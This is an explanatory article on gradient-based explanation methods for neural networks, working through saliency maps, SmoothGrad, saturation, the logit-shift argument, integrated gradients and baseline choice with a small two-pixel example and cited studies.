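# Explaining neural networks with gradients and hidden layers, compared with model-agnostic methods

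## Networks, gradients and the kinds of explanation

An explanation method for neural networks takes a trained network and one of its outputs and produces an account of where that output came from. The account may be a heatmap over a photograph, a score for each word in a sentence, or a claim about what information an inner layer holds. Such methods are needed because engineers specify how a network learns, but what it learns is spread over millions or billions of numbers that nobody wrote and that mean little on inspection.

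Direct methods use the network's gradients or the values inside it. Model-agnostic methods only feed the network inputs and record its outputs. The best known of these are LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input, and SHAP, which divides an output among the input features using a rule from game theory. A network small enough to work through by hand can introduce most of the concepts needed to compare the two families.

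### A network as a chain of layers

A neural network is a function that takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and outputs numbers, such as a score for each kind of object. It computes the output through a chain of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before, forms several weighted sums of them, adds a constant (the bias) to each sum, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. A popular choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers. Each layer is made up of units, and the number a unit produces for a given input is its activation. The weights and biases stay fixed after training, while the activations depend on the input.

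Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the whole chain as one nested formula. With a single hidden layer, the formula is *f*(*x*) = *W*²φ(*W*¹*x* + *b*¹) + *b*², where each *W* is a table of weights, each *b* is a list of biases and φ is the nonlinear function. The raised numbers are layer numbers, not powers. Ye (2026) points out in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* that without a nonlinear step, a deep network could compute nothing beyond what a single layer can. This is because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum.

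Our example is an image of two pixels, with brightness *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 1, and a network with three hidden units that scores the image as "cat" or "dog". The discussion of gradients below uses the last column of the table.

| Quantity | How the network computes it | Value | Rate at which the cat score changes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | input | 2 | 3 |
| *x*₂ | input | 1 | 1 |
| *h*₁ | ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) | 2 | 2 |
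| *h*₂ | ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 2) | 1 | −1 |
| *h*₃ | ReLU(*x*₁ − 3*x*₂) | 0 | 3 |
| cat score | 2*h*₁ − *h*₂ + 3*h*₃ | 3 | 1 |
| dog score | *h*₂ + *h*₃ | 1 | 0 |

The two scores at the end, 3 and 1, are logits, raw numbers that can be negative and need not add up to a particular total. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. Here *e*³ is about 20.1 and *e*¹ about 2.7, so the cat probability is 20.1/22.8, or 0.88, and the dog probability is 0.12. Only the difference between the logits matters, so adding 5 to both would not change the probabilities.

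### Gradients and the backward pass

If the first pixel were slightly brighter, 2.1 instead of 2, the network would give *h*₁ = 2.1, *h*₂ = 0.9, *h*₃ = 0 and a cat logit of 3.3. Raising the input by 0.1 raises the logit by 0.3, a rate of 3. The same experiment on the second pixel gives a rate of 1. The list of these rates, (3, 1), is the input gradient of the cat logit.

The rates describe only small changes. If the first pixel rises to 4, the gradient predicts a logit of 9, but the network produces 11 because *h*₂ switches off and *h*₃ switches on along the way.

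Nudging inputs one at a time is impractical for real images, because a colour picture 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 input numbers and would need as many extra runs. Backpropagation gets the same rates by starting at the output and working towards the input. The cat logit is 2*h*₁ − *h*₂ + 3*h*₃, so its rates with respect to the three hidden units are 2, −1 and 3. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives the rule for the next step back, through the ReLUs: the gradient passes unchanged where the number entering the ReLU was positive, and stops where it was not. So *h*₃, which is off, contributes nothing. The first pixel enters *h*₁ with weight 1 and *h*₂ with weight −1, so its rate is 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 3. The second enters both with weight 1, so its rate is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 1.

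The backward pass saves work by computing each intermediate rate once and reusing it for everything earlier in the chain. If the image had a thousand pixels, the three rates at the hidden layer would stay the same, and each pixel would need only its own short sum. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports that computing the whole gradient of a single output takes less than six times as many operations as running the function once, and typically two to three times as many, regardless of the number of inputs. In a timing test on a thermodynamics formula with 50 variables, the backward method took about twice as long as evaluating the formula, while nudging the variables numerically took almost 29 times as long. The backward method needs extra memory, because the forward run has to keep its intermediate values until the backward pass reaches them.

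Training uses the same procedure to find how the network's error changes with its weights. For an explanation, the weights stay fixed and the pass continues back to the input. The pass also gives the rates for every hidden unit along the way, as the last column of the table shows. Grad-CAM, which makes heatmaps from a late layer of an image classifier, uses these hidden-unit rates.

The explanation can also depend on which output is differentiated. Simonyan and his co-authors used logits. In describing a related technique, which generates a typical image of a class, they explained that a class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. In the two-pixel network, brightening the second pixel raises the cat and dog logits at the same rate of 1, so the gap between them stays at 2 and the cat probability does not change. The second pixel therefore affects the cat logit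 but, near this image, not the cat probability.

### Convolutional layers and transformers

Most image classifiers in the literature on these methods are convolutional networks. In a convolutional layer, each unit depends on only a small patch of the image, and the layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called its feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Simonyan and colleagues used a network with five such layers, the first with 64 filters and the others with 256 each. It ends in 1,000 logits, one for each class in the ImageNet photograph collection. A convolutional layer still computes weighted sums, so the nested formula and the backward pass are unchanged. Because a feature map keeps the rough layout of the image, a method can trace an activation back to a region.

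Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a list of numbers, its hidden state, which the layers revise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes each layer as making two additions to this list. An attention module adds information from other tokens' positions, and then a small network of the kind described above adds the result of processing each position by itself. The hidden state after any layer is therefore the starting list plus everything added so far. At the end, the model converts a hidden state into logits, one for each token that might come next. A token can't be changed by a small amount, so gradient methods for text differentiate with respect to the starting lists of numbers.

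### Three questions

"Why did the network output 'cat'?" combines at least three questions, and much confusion about explanation methods comes from answering one with evidence about another. Barez and colleagues distinguish them roughly as follows: attribution identifies which inputs matter, probing establishes what information can be recovered from a layer, and mechanistic analysis works out how the computation produces the behaviour.

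For the two-pixel network all three have exact answers, and the answers differ.

Which inputs mattered? For the cat probability, near this image, only the first pixel.

The hidden layer contains information about both pixels. As long as *h*₁ and *h*₂ are on, the second pixel's brightness equals (*h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1)/2, which here is (2 + 1 − 1)/2 = 1. A probe, which is a small model trained to predict some property from hidden activations, would recover that brightness perfectly.

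The probabilities depend on the cat logit minus the dog logit, which is 2*h*₁ − 2*h*₂ when *h*₃ is off. The second pixel enters *h*₁ and *h*₂ with the same weight, so it cancels in the subtraction. The layer therefore holds information about the second pixel that a probe can read without error but that has no effect on the decision. The units themselves still affect the decision, since intervening on the hidden layer by setting *h*₂ to zero raises the cat probability from 0.88 to 0.98.

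Nobody can do this algebra by eye in a real network, so researchers have to infer each answer from measurements. The kinds of explanation also overlap in practice. Barez and colleagues note that gradient attribution can be applied to hidden layers as well as inputs, and that a probe can become part of a mechanistic argument once researchers use its findings to change the network's activations and observe the result.

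### What access each method needs

The methods also differ in how much of the network they require a person to have.

| Method | Access needed | Question it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, SHAP | Run the network on chosen inputs and read the outputs | Which inputs mattered |
| Saliency maps, integrated gradients | The gradient of an output with respect to the input | Which inputs mattered |
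| Grad-CAM | Feature maps of a late layer, and gradients there | Which regions of the image mattered |
| Probes | Hidden activations, and examples labelled with the property | What a layer contains |
| Interventions on activations | Read and overwrite activations during a run | What the network does with it |

This is a practical constraint, because somebody who uses a model through a company's service often gets only its outputs, which rules out every row but the first. Methods that see only inputs and outputs are also limited in principle, because they cannot distinguish two networks that agree on every input but compute their answers differently.

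Input gradients don't clearly belong on either side of this border. Computing them efficiently requires access to the inside of the network, but they depend only on the function it computes, so two networks that give the same output for every input also have the same gradients. (The nudging experiment above recovered a rate of 3 without looking inside the network.) A plain saliency map is therefore a direct method in how it gets its numbers, but enough queries could reveal just as much about the inside. Grad-CAM and probes are different because their results depend on what one particular layer holds.

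### Two uses of "post-hoc"

The term "post-hoc", literally "after the event", is common in the literature but can be confusing. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, use it for methods that explain a model after it has been trained, in contrast to building a model to be interpretable from the start. They concede that the terminology is not standardised, and add that many post-hoc methods are model-agnostic but need not be.

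Other authors blur the two ideas, using "post-hoc" to suggest LIME and SHAP as opposed to methods that look inside the model. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) defines the popular post-hoc approaches as approximating a model's reasoning "on the basis of its prior record of inputs and outputs". That definition fits LIME well but saliency maps badly, yet the article also counts saliency maps as post-hoc. A 2026 review for physicists, *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, calls post-hoc methods "typically model-agnostic" but includes probes, which require hidden activations.

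Saliency maps, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and probes are all literally post-hoc, because they apply to a network after training, as LIME and SHAP do. *DD-CAM* (2026), a paper on heatmaps for vision models, classes nearly all of these methods as "post-hoc", then divides them into model-agnostic and "model-specific" ones. This division is right, but the term "model-specific" is used inconsistently. The article on medical AI applies it to saliency maps because they work only for neural networks and other models with gradients. Madsen and colleagues reserve it for methods tied to one architecture, and put gradient methods elsewhere. The term "direct" avoids this disagreement because it refers only to whether a method uses gradients or activations.

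*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), which discusses both SHAP and Grad-CAM, states that a post-hoc explanation is an output of the explanation method, not of the model, and that the two may not match. This applies to both families of methods. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the network computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, and an explanation can have either one without the other.

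## Input gradients and saliency maps

A saliency map turns an input gradient into a picture. Simonyan and colleagues motivated it with a very simple model: if a class score is just a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but near any particular image a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights in that approximation are the input gradient. This leads to a short recipe:

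1. Choose a class, usually the one with the highest score, and take its logit.
2. Run one backward pass to get the logit's input gradient.
3. Drop the signs. A colour pixel has three rates, for red, green and blue, so keep the largest.

For the two-pixel image above, the gradient of the cat logit is (3, 1), which gives a map of (3, 1). The gradient of the dog logit is (−1, 1), which gives a map of (1, 1).

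The same gradient can produce quite different maps, depending on how it is displayed. Dropping the signs hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score, but Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that it made maps of photographs clearer. They suggest that a ball produces negative gradients when it is dark on a bright background and positive ones when it is bright on a dark background. For handwritten digits, which are always white on black in the usual dataset, the sign is informative. They also recommend capping the top 1% of values, because a few pixels have such large gradients that the rest of the map can come out almost black.

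The map measures only how strongly the logit responds to an infinitesimal change in each pixel of this image. Simonyan and colleagues expected the high-scoring pixels to lie on the object, and tested this by entering a contest for locating objects in ImageNet photographs. They used the map to seed a colour-based segmentation, then drew a box around the result. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network had never been trained on object locations. So the gradient does contain information about where objects are. This doesn't establish which parts of the image the network relied on, since a network can also use the background.

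### Saturation

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) shows where gradients fail, using a small network that computes *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂). This function adds its two inputs and caps the sum at 1. It could describe a car detector that requires only one visible wheel, applied to a photograph showing two.

The network *f* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂) has only one ReLU. At the input (1, 1), the ReLU receives −1, so it outputs zero and passes no gradient back. Both input gradients are therefore zero, and the saliency map is blank. Yet the two inputs together produce the whole output, which is 1 here and would be 0 if both inputs were zero.

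The gradient is correct, because changing either input slightly does not change the output. Removing one input completely doesn't change it either, because *f*(0, 1) is still 1. So methods that delete one input at a time also fail here, as Shrikumar and colleagues point out. The output falls only if both inputs are removed.

The example shows the difference between sensitivity and contribution, which are often both called "importance". Sensitivity is how the output would respond to a small change in an input from its current value. Contribution is how much of the output an input accounts for, relative to a starting point. At (1, 1) the output has zero sensitivity to each input, but relative to (0, 0) the inputs together contribute 1, or half each by symmetry. The two measures differ here because the output is saturated, meaning that it has levelled off and the inputs that helped bring it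 to that level no longer affect it locally.

Multiplying each gradient by its input, a common variant, doesn't fix saturation, because a zero gradient still gives a score of zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the resulting scores add up to the change in output only when the function is linear, and that the plain map has no such guarantee. Integrated gradients, covered in the next section, deals with saturation by collecting gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

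### Why the maps look noisy

Saliency maps of real photographs tend to be grainy, with bright pixels scattered over both the object and the background. Much of this graininess comes from ReLUs. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient changes abruptly between pieces even though its output is continuous.

The two-pixel network has such a boundary at (3, 1), where *h*₂ switches off and *h*₃ switches on. At (2.99, 1), the cat logit is 5.97 and its gradient is (3, 1). At (3.01, 1), the logit is 6.05 and the gradient is (5, −7). The two images and their scores are nearly identical, but the pixel ranked higher in the saliency map changes from the first to the second.

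A large network has a great many of these boundaries. Smilkov and colleagues gradually changed a photograph's pixel values in a random direction, by so little that the first and last images looked the same and the network classified every image along the way correctly. The gradient at a single pixel still fluctuated sharply. Ordinary training does not prevent these fluctuations, because it rewards correct outputs and does not directly constrain input gradients, as *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) points out.

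"Noise" is slightly misleading, because backpropagation computes the gradient exactly. Smilkov and colleagues left open whether the graininess faithfully shows that scattered pixels matter to the network or only reflects local variation with little meaning, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes the question as unsettled. It is difficult partly because both can be true. The network may be sensitive to tiny changes in those pixels, while that sensitivity reveals little about the effect of any change large enough to see.

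### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues proposed averaging over the fluctuations. Their method, SmoothGrad, makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, computes a map for every copy and takes the mean:

*M̂*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *M*(*x* + *ε*ₖ), with each *ε*ₖ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*.

Here *M* is the ordinary gradient map, *n* is the number of copies and *σ* sets the strength of the noise. They recommend noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. The method therefore needs about 50 backward passes instead of one.

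In the two-pixel network, modest noise centred on (3, 1) leaves *h*₂ and *h*₃ each on about half the time, and the average gradient is (4, −3). If the noise is much larger than a hundredth, moving the image by a hundredth in either direction barely changes this average, so the two nearly identical images now get nearly identical maps.

The averaging also changes what the map describes. Sarpong and Commey show that the average of the signed gradients is exactly the gradient of a different function, the network's average output over noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad is thus a precise explanation of a smoothed version of the network. It is also equivalent to a form of LIME, which a later section covers. If the signs are dropped before averaging, the map is no longer the gradient of any smoothed model. This can also reverse the ranking of the pixels. At (3, 1), averaging first gives (4, 3),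 while dropping the signs first gives about (4, 4.1).

Smoothing does not solve saturation either. For min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂) at (1, 1), noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 almost never brings the sum below 1, so the smoothed gradient is still essentially zero. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the smoothed gradient rises to only 0.08 for each input.

The noise can also push pixels outside the range an image file allows, to values the network was never trained on. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies these samples as a source of leftover noise in SmoothGrad maps and puts its proportion as high as 12.6%.

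The original evidence for SmoothGrad was visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those from plain gradients or integrated gradients, explaining that they had no correct answers to compare against. Their comparison supports the maps' plausibility but does not test their faithfulness.

### Smoothness against faithfulness

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, try to measure what is lost by smoothing. They split a saliency map into spatial frequencies, from low (broad patches of light and dark) to high (pixel-to-pixel grain). Their "expected frequency" is the average of these frequencies, weighted by each one's share of the map's power, so a grainier map has a higher value.

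Differentiation amplifies a function's high frequencies, since a small but rapid ripple has steep slopes. Averaging over noisy copies of the input suppresses those frequencies. SmoothGrad does both, so it keeps a middle band of frequencies that depends on the noise level.

They define the "explanation gap" as the squared difference between the gradient of the real network and the gradient of the smoother function that a method implicitly explains. That smoother function usually can't be written down, so they instead measure how far the method moves the expected frequency from that of the plain gradient. The table gives some of their results, scaled by 10,000 and averaged over 1,000 images. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The gaps are in brackets, and small discrepancies are due to rounding.

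| Network and data | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with ReLUs, Imagenette | 0.390 (0) | 0.286 (0.104) | 0.293 (0.097) |
| Same design with smoothed ReLUs, Imagenette | 0.202 (0) | 0.196 (0.005) | 0.177 (0.025) |
| ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, ImageNet | 0.263 (0) | 0.247 (0.017) | 0.133 (0.130) |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.222 (0) | 0.221 (0.001) | 0.181 (0.041) |

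Replacing each ReLU with a rounded version before training (second row) roughly halved the expected frequency of the plain gradient, a larger reduction than SmoothGrad achieved on the original network. Applying SmoothGrad to the modified network then removed little more. This suggests that much of the grain is part of the function the network computes, and that changing the network's design can reduce it.

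The appendices to *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* add some caveats. Smoother activations lowered accuracy when training ran to completion, so the main comparison stops training early, at a validation accuracy of 60% for Imagenette. In a vision transformer, the smoother activation gave a slightly higher expected frequency than ReLU (0.248 against 0.239), the reverse of what the theory predicts. Adding noise to the training images barely changed the spectrum, although Smilkov and colleagues had found that it made maps visibly sharper.

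The gap is also a limited measure of faithfulness. It can show how much a method has smoothed the gradient, but not whether the gradient was a good explanation. The plain gradient scores zero by definition, because other methods are measured against it. On min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂), the blank map would therefore have no gap, even though it misses both contributions. The substitute also compares only overall frequencies, so a map turned upside down would score the same as the original.

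### Training networks for steadier gradients

Smoothing a trained network's saliency map explains a different function from the deployed network. Two papers from 2026 instead change the training so that the deployed network's plain gradient is steadier.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, argue that training with a larger learning rate, or bigger steps, can be enough to make input gradients steadier. Large steps tend to steer training away from sharply curved solutions, and the paper includes a proof, under idealised conditions, that this also limits how fast the input gradient can change. To measure steadiness, they searched for the tiny change to each image that turned the gradient furthest while leaving the network's output nearly the same. Their score runs from about 0, for no change in direction, to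 2, for a complete reversal.

For a ResNet-50 trained on Imagenette, a larger learning rate cut the average score from 0.61 to 0.10 and raised accuracy from 77% to 83%. For a vision transformer, the score fell from 0.11 to 0.07 and accuracy rose from 67% to 73%. Penalising steep input gradients directly gave similar steadiness and slightly higher accuracy, but took about four times as long. The experiments used networks trained from scratch on a small dataset, leaving larger datasets and pretrained transformers for future work.

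One of their comparisons shows the risk of treating steadiness as a goal. Replacing the ReLUs in an already trained ResNet-50 with smooth functions lowered the score to 0.00, the best possible, but also lowered accuracy to 10%, which is chance with ten classes.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, use adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered slightly to cause as much error as possible. Their reasoning starts from a single unit, *H*(*w*·*x*), where *w* is its list of weights and *H* its activation function. Between two images *x* and *x*′, they show that the gradient changes by at most

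max|*H*″| × ‖*w*‖² × ‖*x*′ − *x*‖,

where *H*″ is the curvature of the activation function and the double bars denote length. Less curvature or smaller weights therefore mean a steadier map. (The bound is no help at the corner of a ReLU, where the slope jumps and the curvature has no finite value.)

Adversarial training made saliency maps sparser, and steadier when random noise was added to the images. But it made them less steady on another measure, how much the map changes relative to the change in the logits. Adding a layer that blurs the feature maps early in the network helped, although the ordinary network still did best on this measure on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the scores were 2.33 for ordinary training, 2.55 for adversarial training and 2.54 for adversarial training with blurring, where lower is better.

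Accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.8% on CIFAR-10 with both changes, and from 96.3% to 66.6% on Imagenette. The larger learning rate, by contrast, improved accuracy, though the two papers measure steadiness differently and their numbers are not comparable.

Bhusal and colleagues also showed maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. When asked whether the explanation led them to trust the classification, the students gave an average rating of 2.02 out of 5 for the ordinary network and 3.14 for the network with both changes. The images came from CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing pictures, and on both datasets the more trusted network was about ten percentage points less accurate. Cleaner maps evidently made the students more confident, but their confidence didn't match how reliable the networks were.

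Better-looking maps can mislead researchers in a similar way. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) warns that a map's agreement with the object's outline, its stability when the image changes, and its faithfulness are separate properties. If training improves one, researchers still need separate evidence that it improves the others.

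### The logit-shift argument

A different objection applies even to perfectly smooth maps. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, argue that the gradient of a single logit may have nothing to do with how a network tells classes apart. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.
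2. Take any function *g* of the image and add *g*(*x*) to every logit. The differences stay the same, so the probabilities stay the same for every possible image.
3. The gradient of every logit nevertheless changes, by the gradient of *g*.
4. Since *g* can be any function, two classifiers with identical probabilities everywhere can have completely different logit gradients.

If *g* is 10*x*₂ in the two-pixel network, the gradient of the cat logit changes from (3, 1) to (3, 11), and the second pixel now scores far higher than the first on the saliency map. The new network still gives every image the same cat probability as the old one.

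This matters even if nobody tampers with the network. The usual training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine *g* either, and training could produce any version of it. Deliberate manipulation is also practical, in this way or others. In experiments in *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023), an extra training term pushed the input gradients towards a meaningless patch in the top left corner of each image. Accuracy did not fall, and SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps became uninterpretable too.

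This doesn't explain why the maps of ordinary networks often highlight the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that each logit also acts as a rough model of what images of its class look like, so its gradient picks out features typical of the class. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by training some networks to make this implicit model better and one to make it worse. The maps got better or worse along with the implicit model.

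They then used the maps to choose which pixels to remove from images given to an ordinary network. The improved networks' maps were better than the ordinary network's own gradients at finding pixels it could do without. This fits their hypothesis, but it also casts doubt on such removal tests as proof of faithfulness, because a map can apparently do well by locating the object, even if it comes from another network.

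Differentiating a quantity that *g* cannot affect answers the logit-shift argument. One such quantity is the difference between two logits, because *g* cancels in the subtraction. For the two-pixel image, the gradient of the cat logit minus the dog logit is (3, 1) − (−1, 1) = (4, 0), with or without the shift. Another is the logarithm of a class's probability, whose gradient is the gradient of that class's logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. The shift adds the same amount to both terms, so it cancels. For the cat class, this gives 0.12 × (4, 0), or about (0.48, 0). Both gradients correctly give the second pixel a score of zero, since it has no effect on the probabilities near this image.

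Srinivas and Fleuret prove this invariance, but they also show that it doesn't make gradients reliable in general. Adding a tiny, very rapid ripple to the training error can leave the probabilities almost unchanged while changing the gradient greatly. For example, the ripple 0.001 sin(10,000*x*) can change the gradient by as much as 10. Unlike the shift argument, this one requires the two networks' probabilities to be only nearly equal, and it applies to any choice of output. A defence would have to rule out such ripples, by smoothing or by training.

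Another problem with log-probabilities is that their gradients shrink as the network becomes confident. With two classes, the gradient of the log-probability is the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by one minus the probability, so at a probability of 0.999 it is only a thousandth as large. Srinivas and Fleuret note that random irregularities left over from training can then dominate it. The gradient of the logit difference doesn't shrink this way, but using it requires choosing a rival class, and a 1,000-class network has 999 candidates.

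Neither remedy fixes saturation. Suppose the cat logit is min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂) and the dog logit is always 0. At (1, 1), the gradients of the logit difference and of the log-probability are both zero, although the two pixels together raise the cat probability from 0.50 to 0.73.

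## Integrated gradients and attributions that add up to the output

An input gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each feature. Measuring how much a feature contributes to the output also requires comparing its value in the input with its value at some starting point.

For a linear model this is easy. Suppose a score is 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ and the two pixels have brightness 2 and 1. The first pixel contributes 3 × 2 = 6, the second contributes 1 × 1 = 1, and together they make up the whole score of 7. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that people who work with linear models routinely inspect such products when debugging predictions. Gradient times input is the same calculation for a neural network, with the gradient in place of the coefficients:

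attribution to feature *i* = *x*ᵢ × ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ

In the two-pixel network, the gradient of the cat logit is also (3, 1), so gradient times input gives (6, 1). These add up to 7, but the cat logit is 3. Near this image the network computes 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 4, and the method leaves out the −4, which comes from the biases.

Sundararajan and his co-authors instead start from the total to be divided among the input features. When people credit something for an outcome, they compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. For a network, the comparison is with a baseline, a reference input such as a black image that contains none of the features in question. The attributions must add up to the network's output for the input minus its output for the baseline, a requirement called completeness.

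### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients meets this requirement by collecting gradients along the straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the input *x*:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*α*

Here *α* is the fraction of the way along the line. The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is the change in feature *i* from one end to the other.

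The function min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂), whose plain gradient at (1, 1) is 0 for both inputs, shows how this works. On the first half of the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the inputs sum to less than 1, and the gradient for each is 1. On the second half, the output stays at 1, and both gradients are 0. The average gradient for each input is therefore 0.5. Each input changes by 1, so its attribution is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The two attributions add up to 1, which is how much the output rose.

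In the two-pixel network with a black baseline, *h*₁ is off for the first third of the line, where the gradient of the cat logit is (1, −1). For the rest of the line, the gradient is (3, 1). The averages are 7/3 and 1/3, and multiplying them by the pixels' distances from the baseline, 2 and 1, gives attributions of about 4.67 and 0.33. These add up to 5, which is the change in the cat logit from −2 for the black image to 3 for the input image.

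Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the small changes along a path gives the total change from one end to the other.

A computer approximates the integral with an average over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the attributions within 5% of the correct total, though a translation model needed up to 1,000. They recommend checking the sum and adding steps if it is too far from the correct total. For min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂), ten steps give each input 0.4, for a total of 0.8, while 100 steps give a total of 0.98.

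Integrated gradients can also help find faults in a network. In a network that predicts the activity of molecules, several atoms got identical attributions despite having different neighbours, which revealed a flaw in the network's design. In a network that classifies questions, the attributions pointed to the word "charles" as evidence for a yes/no question.

### The axioms

The case for integrated gradients rests mainly on axioms, or properties that its inventors think any attribution should have. They turned to axioms because they could not find an experiment that would separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network. If deleting the top-ranked pixels lowers the score, for example, the network may simply never have seen an image with holes in it. Besides completeness, the main axioms are:

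- *Sensitivity.* If the input and baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. (This is a different sense of the word from the one above.) Completeness guarantees it.
- *Implementation invariance.* Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- *Dummy.* A feature that never affects the output gets zero.
- *Linearity.* If one network's output is a weighted sum of two others' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
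- *Symmetry.* If swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline, they get equal attributions.

These axioms still allow more than one method, because integrating gradients along any path from the baseline to the input gives complete attributions, and different paths can give different ones. For min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂), raising *x*₁ to 1 before changing *x*₂ gives *x*₁ all the credit, and the opposite order gives it all to *x*₂. Requiring symmetry rules out both paths. The 2017 paper claimed that the straight line is the only path that always respects symmetry. However, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to that paper's uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove four corrected versions,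 one of which replaces symmetry with symmetric monotonicity.

Attributions can also be averaged over several paths. The Shapley value, the rule from game theory behind SHAP, averages over every order in which the features could switch from baseline to input. For the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to *x*₁, because *x*₁ is the smaller input along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley value gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

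### The choice of baseline

The choice of baseline can affect the attributions as much as the choice of method. The table shows integrated gradients for min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂) at the input (1, 1) for three baselines.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Attribution to *x*₁ | Attribution to *x*₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
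| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the earlier car detector example, the last baseline is a photograph that already shows one wheel. Adding the second wheel doesn't change the output, so both inputs get zero attribution. All three rows are correct, but each explains the change in output from a different baseline.

The formula also gives an attribution of zero to any feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, this includes every black pixel, even if the network recognises an object by its black parts.

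Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose score is close to zero, so that the attributions add up to nearly the whole output. The baseline should also contain no signal. A photograph of a microscope could be given an "elephant" score of zero through tiny changes, but the attributions would then partly reflect those changes. Both a black image and random noise qualify. For text, they replace the numbers that represent each word with zeros. No real word is represented by all zeros, but they argue that this baseline works because training tends to give unimportant words small numbers.

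Sarpong and Commey list other baselines in use, including the average input, a blurred copy of the image and a sample of training examples. They conclude that every attribution of this kind depends on choices about the reference, the path or the rule for dividing credit, and that studies should report those choices with the heatmap. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that somebody explaining a real prediction has no correct answer to tune the baseline against.

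### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, needs no explicit baseline. It starts with the output itself, calls that amount "relevance", and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed to its weighted sum. The basic rule is

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ [*a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / (*z*ⱼ + *ε* sign(*z*ⱼ))] × *R*ⱼ

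where *a*ᵢ is the activation of unit *i*, *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight from *i* to *j*, and *z*ⱼ is the whole weighted sum entering *j*, including its bias. The tiny number *ε*, often a millionth, prevents division by zero. A ReLU has only one input, so its relevance passes through unchanged.

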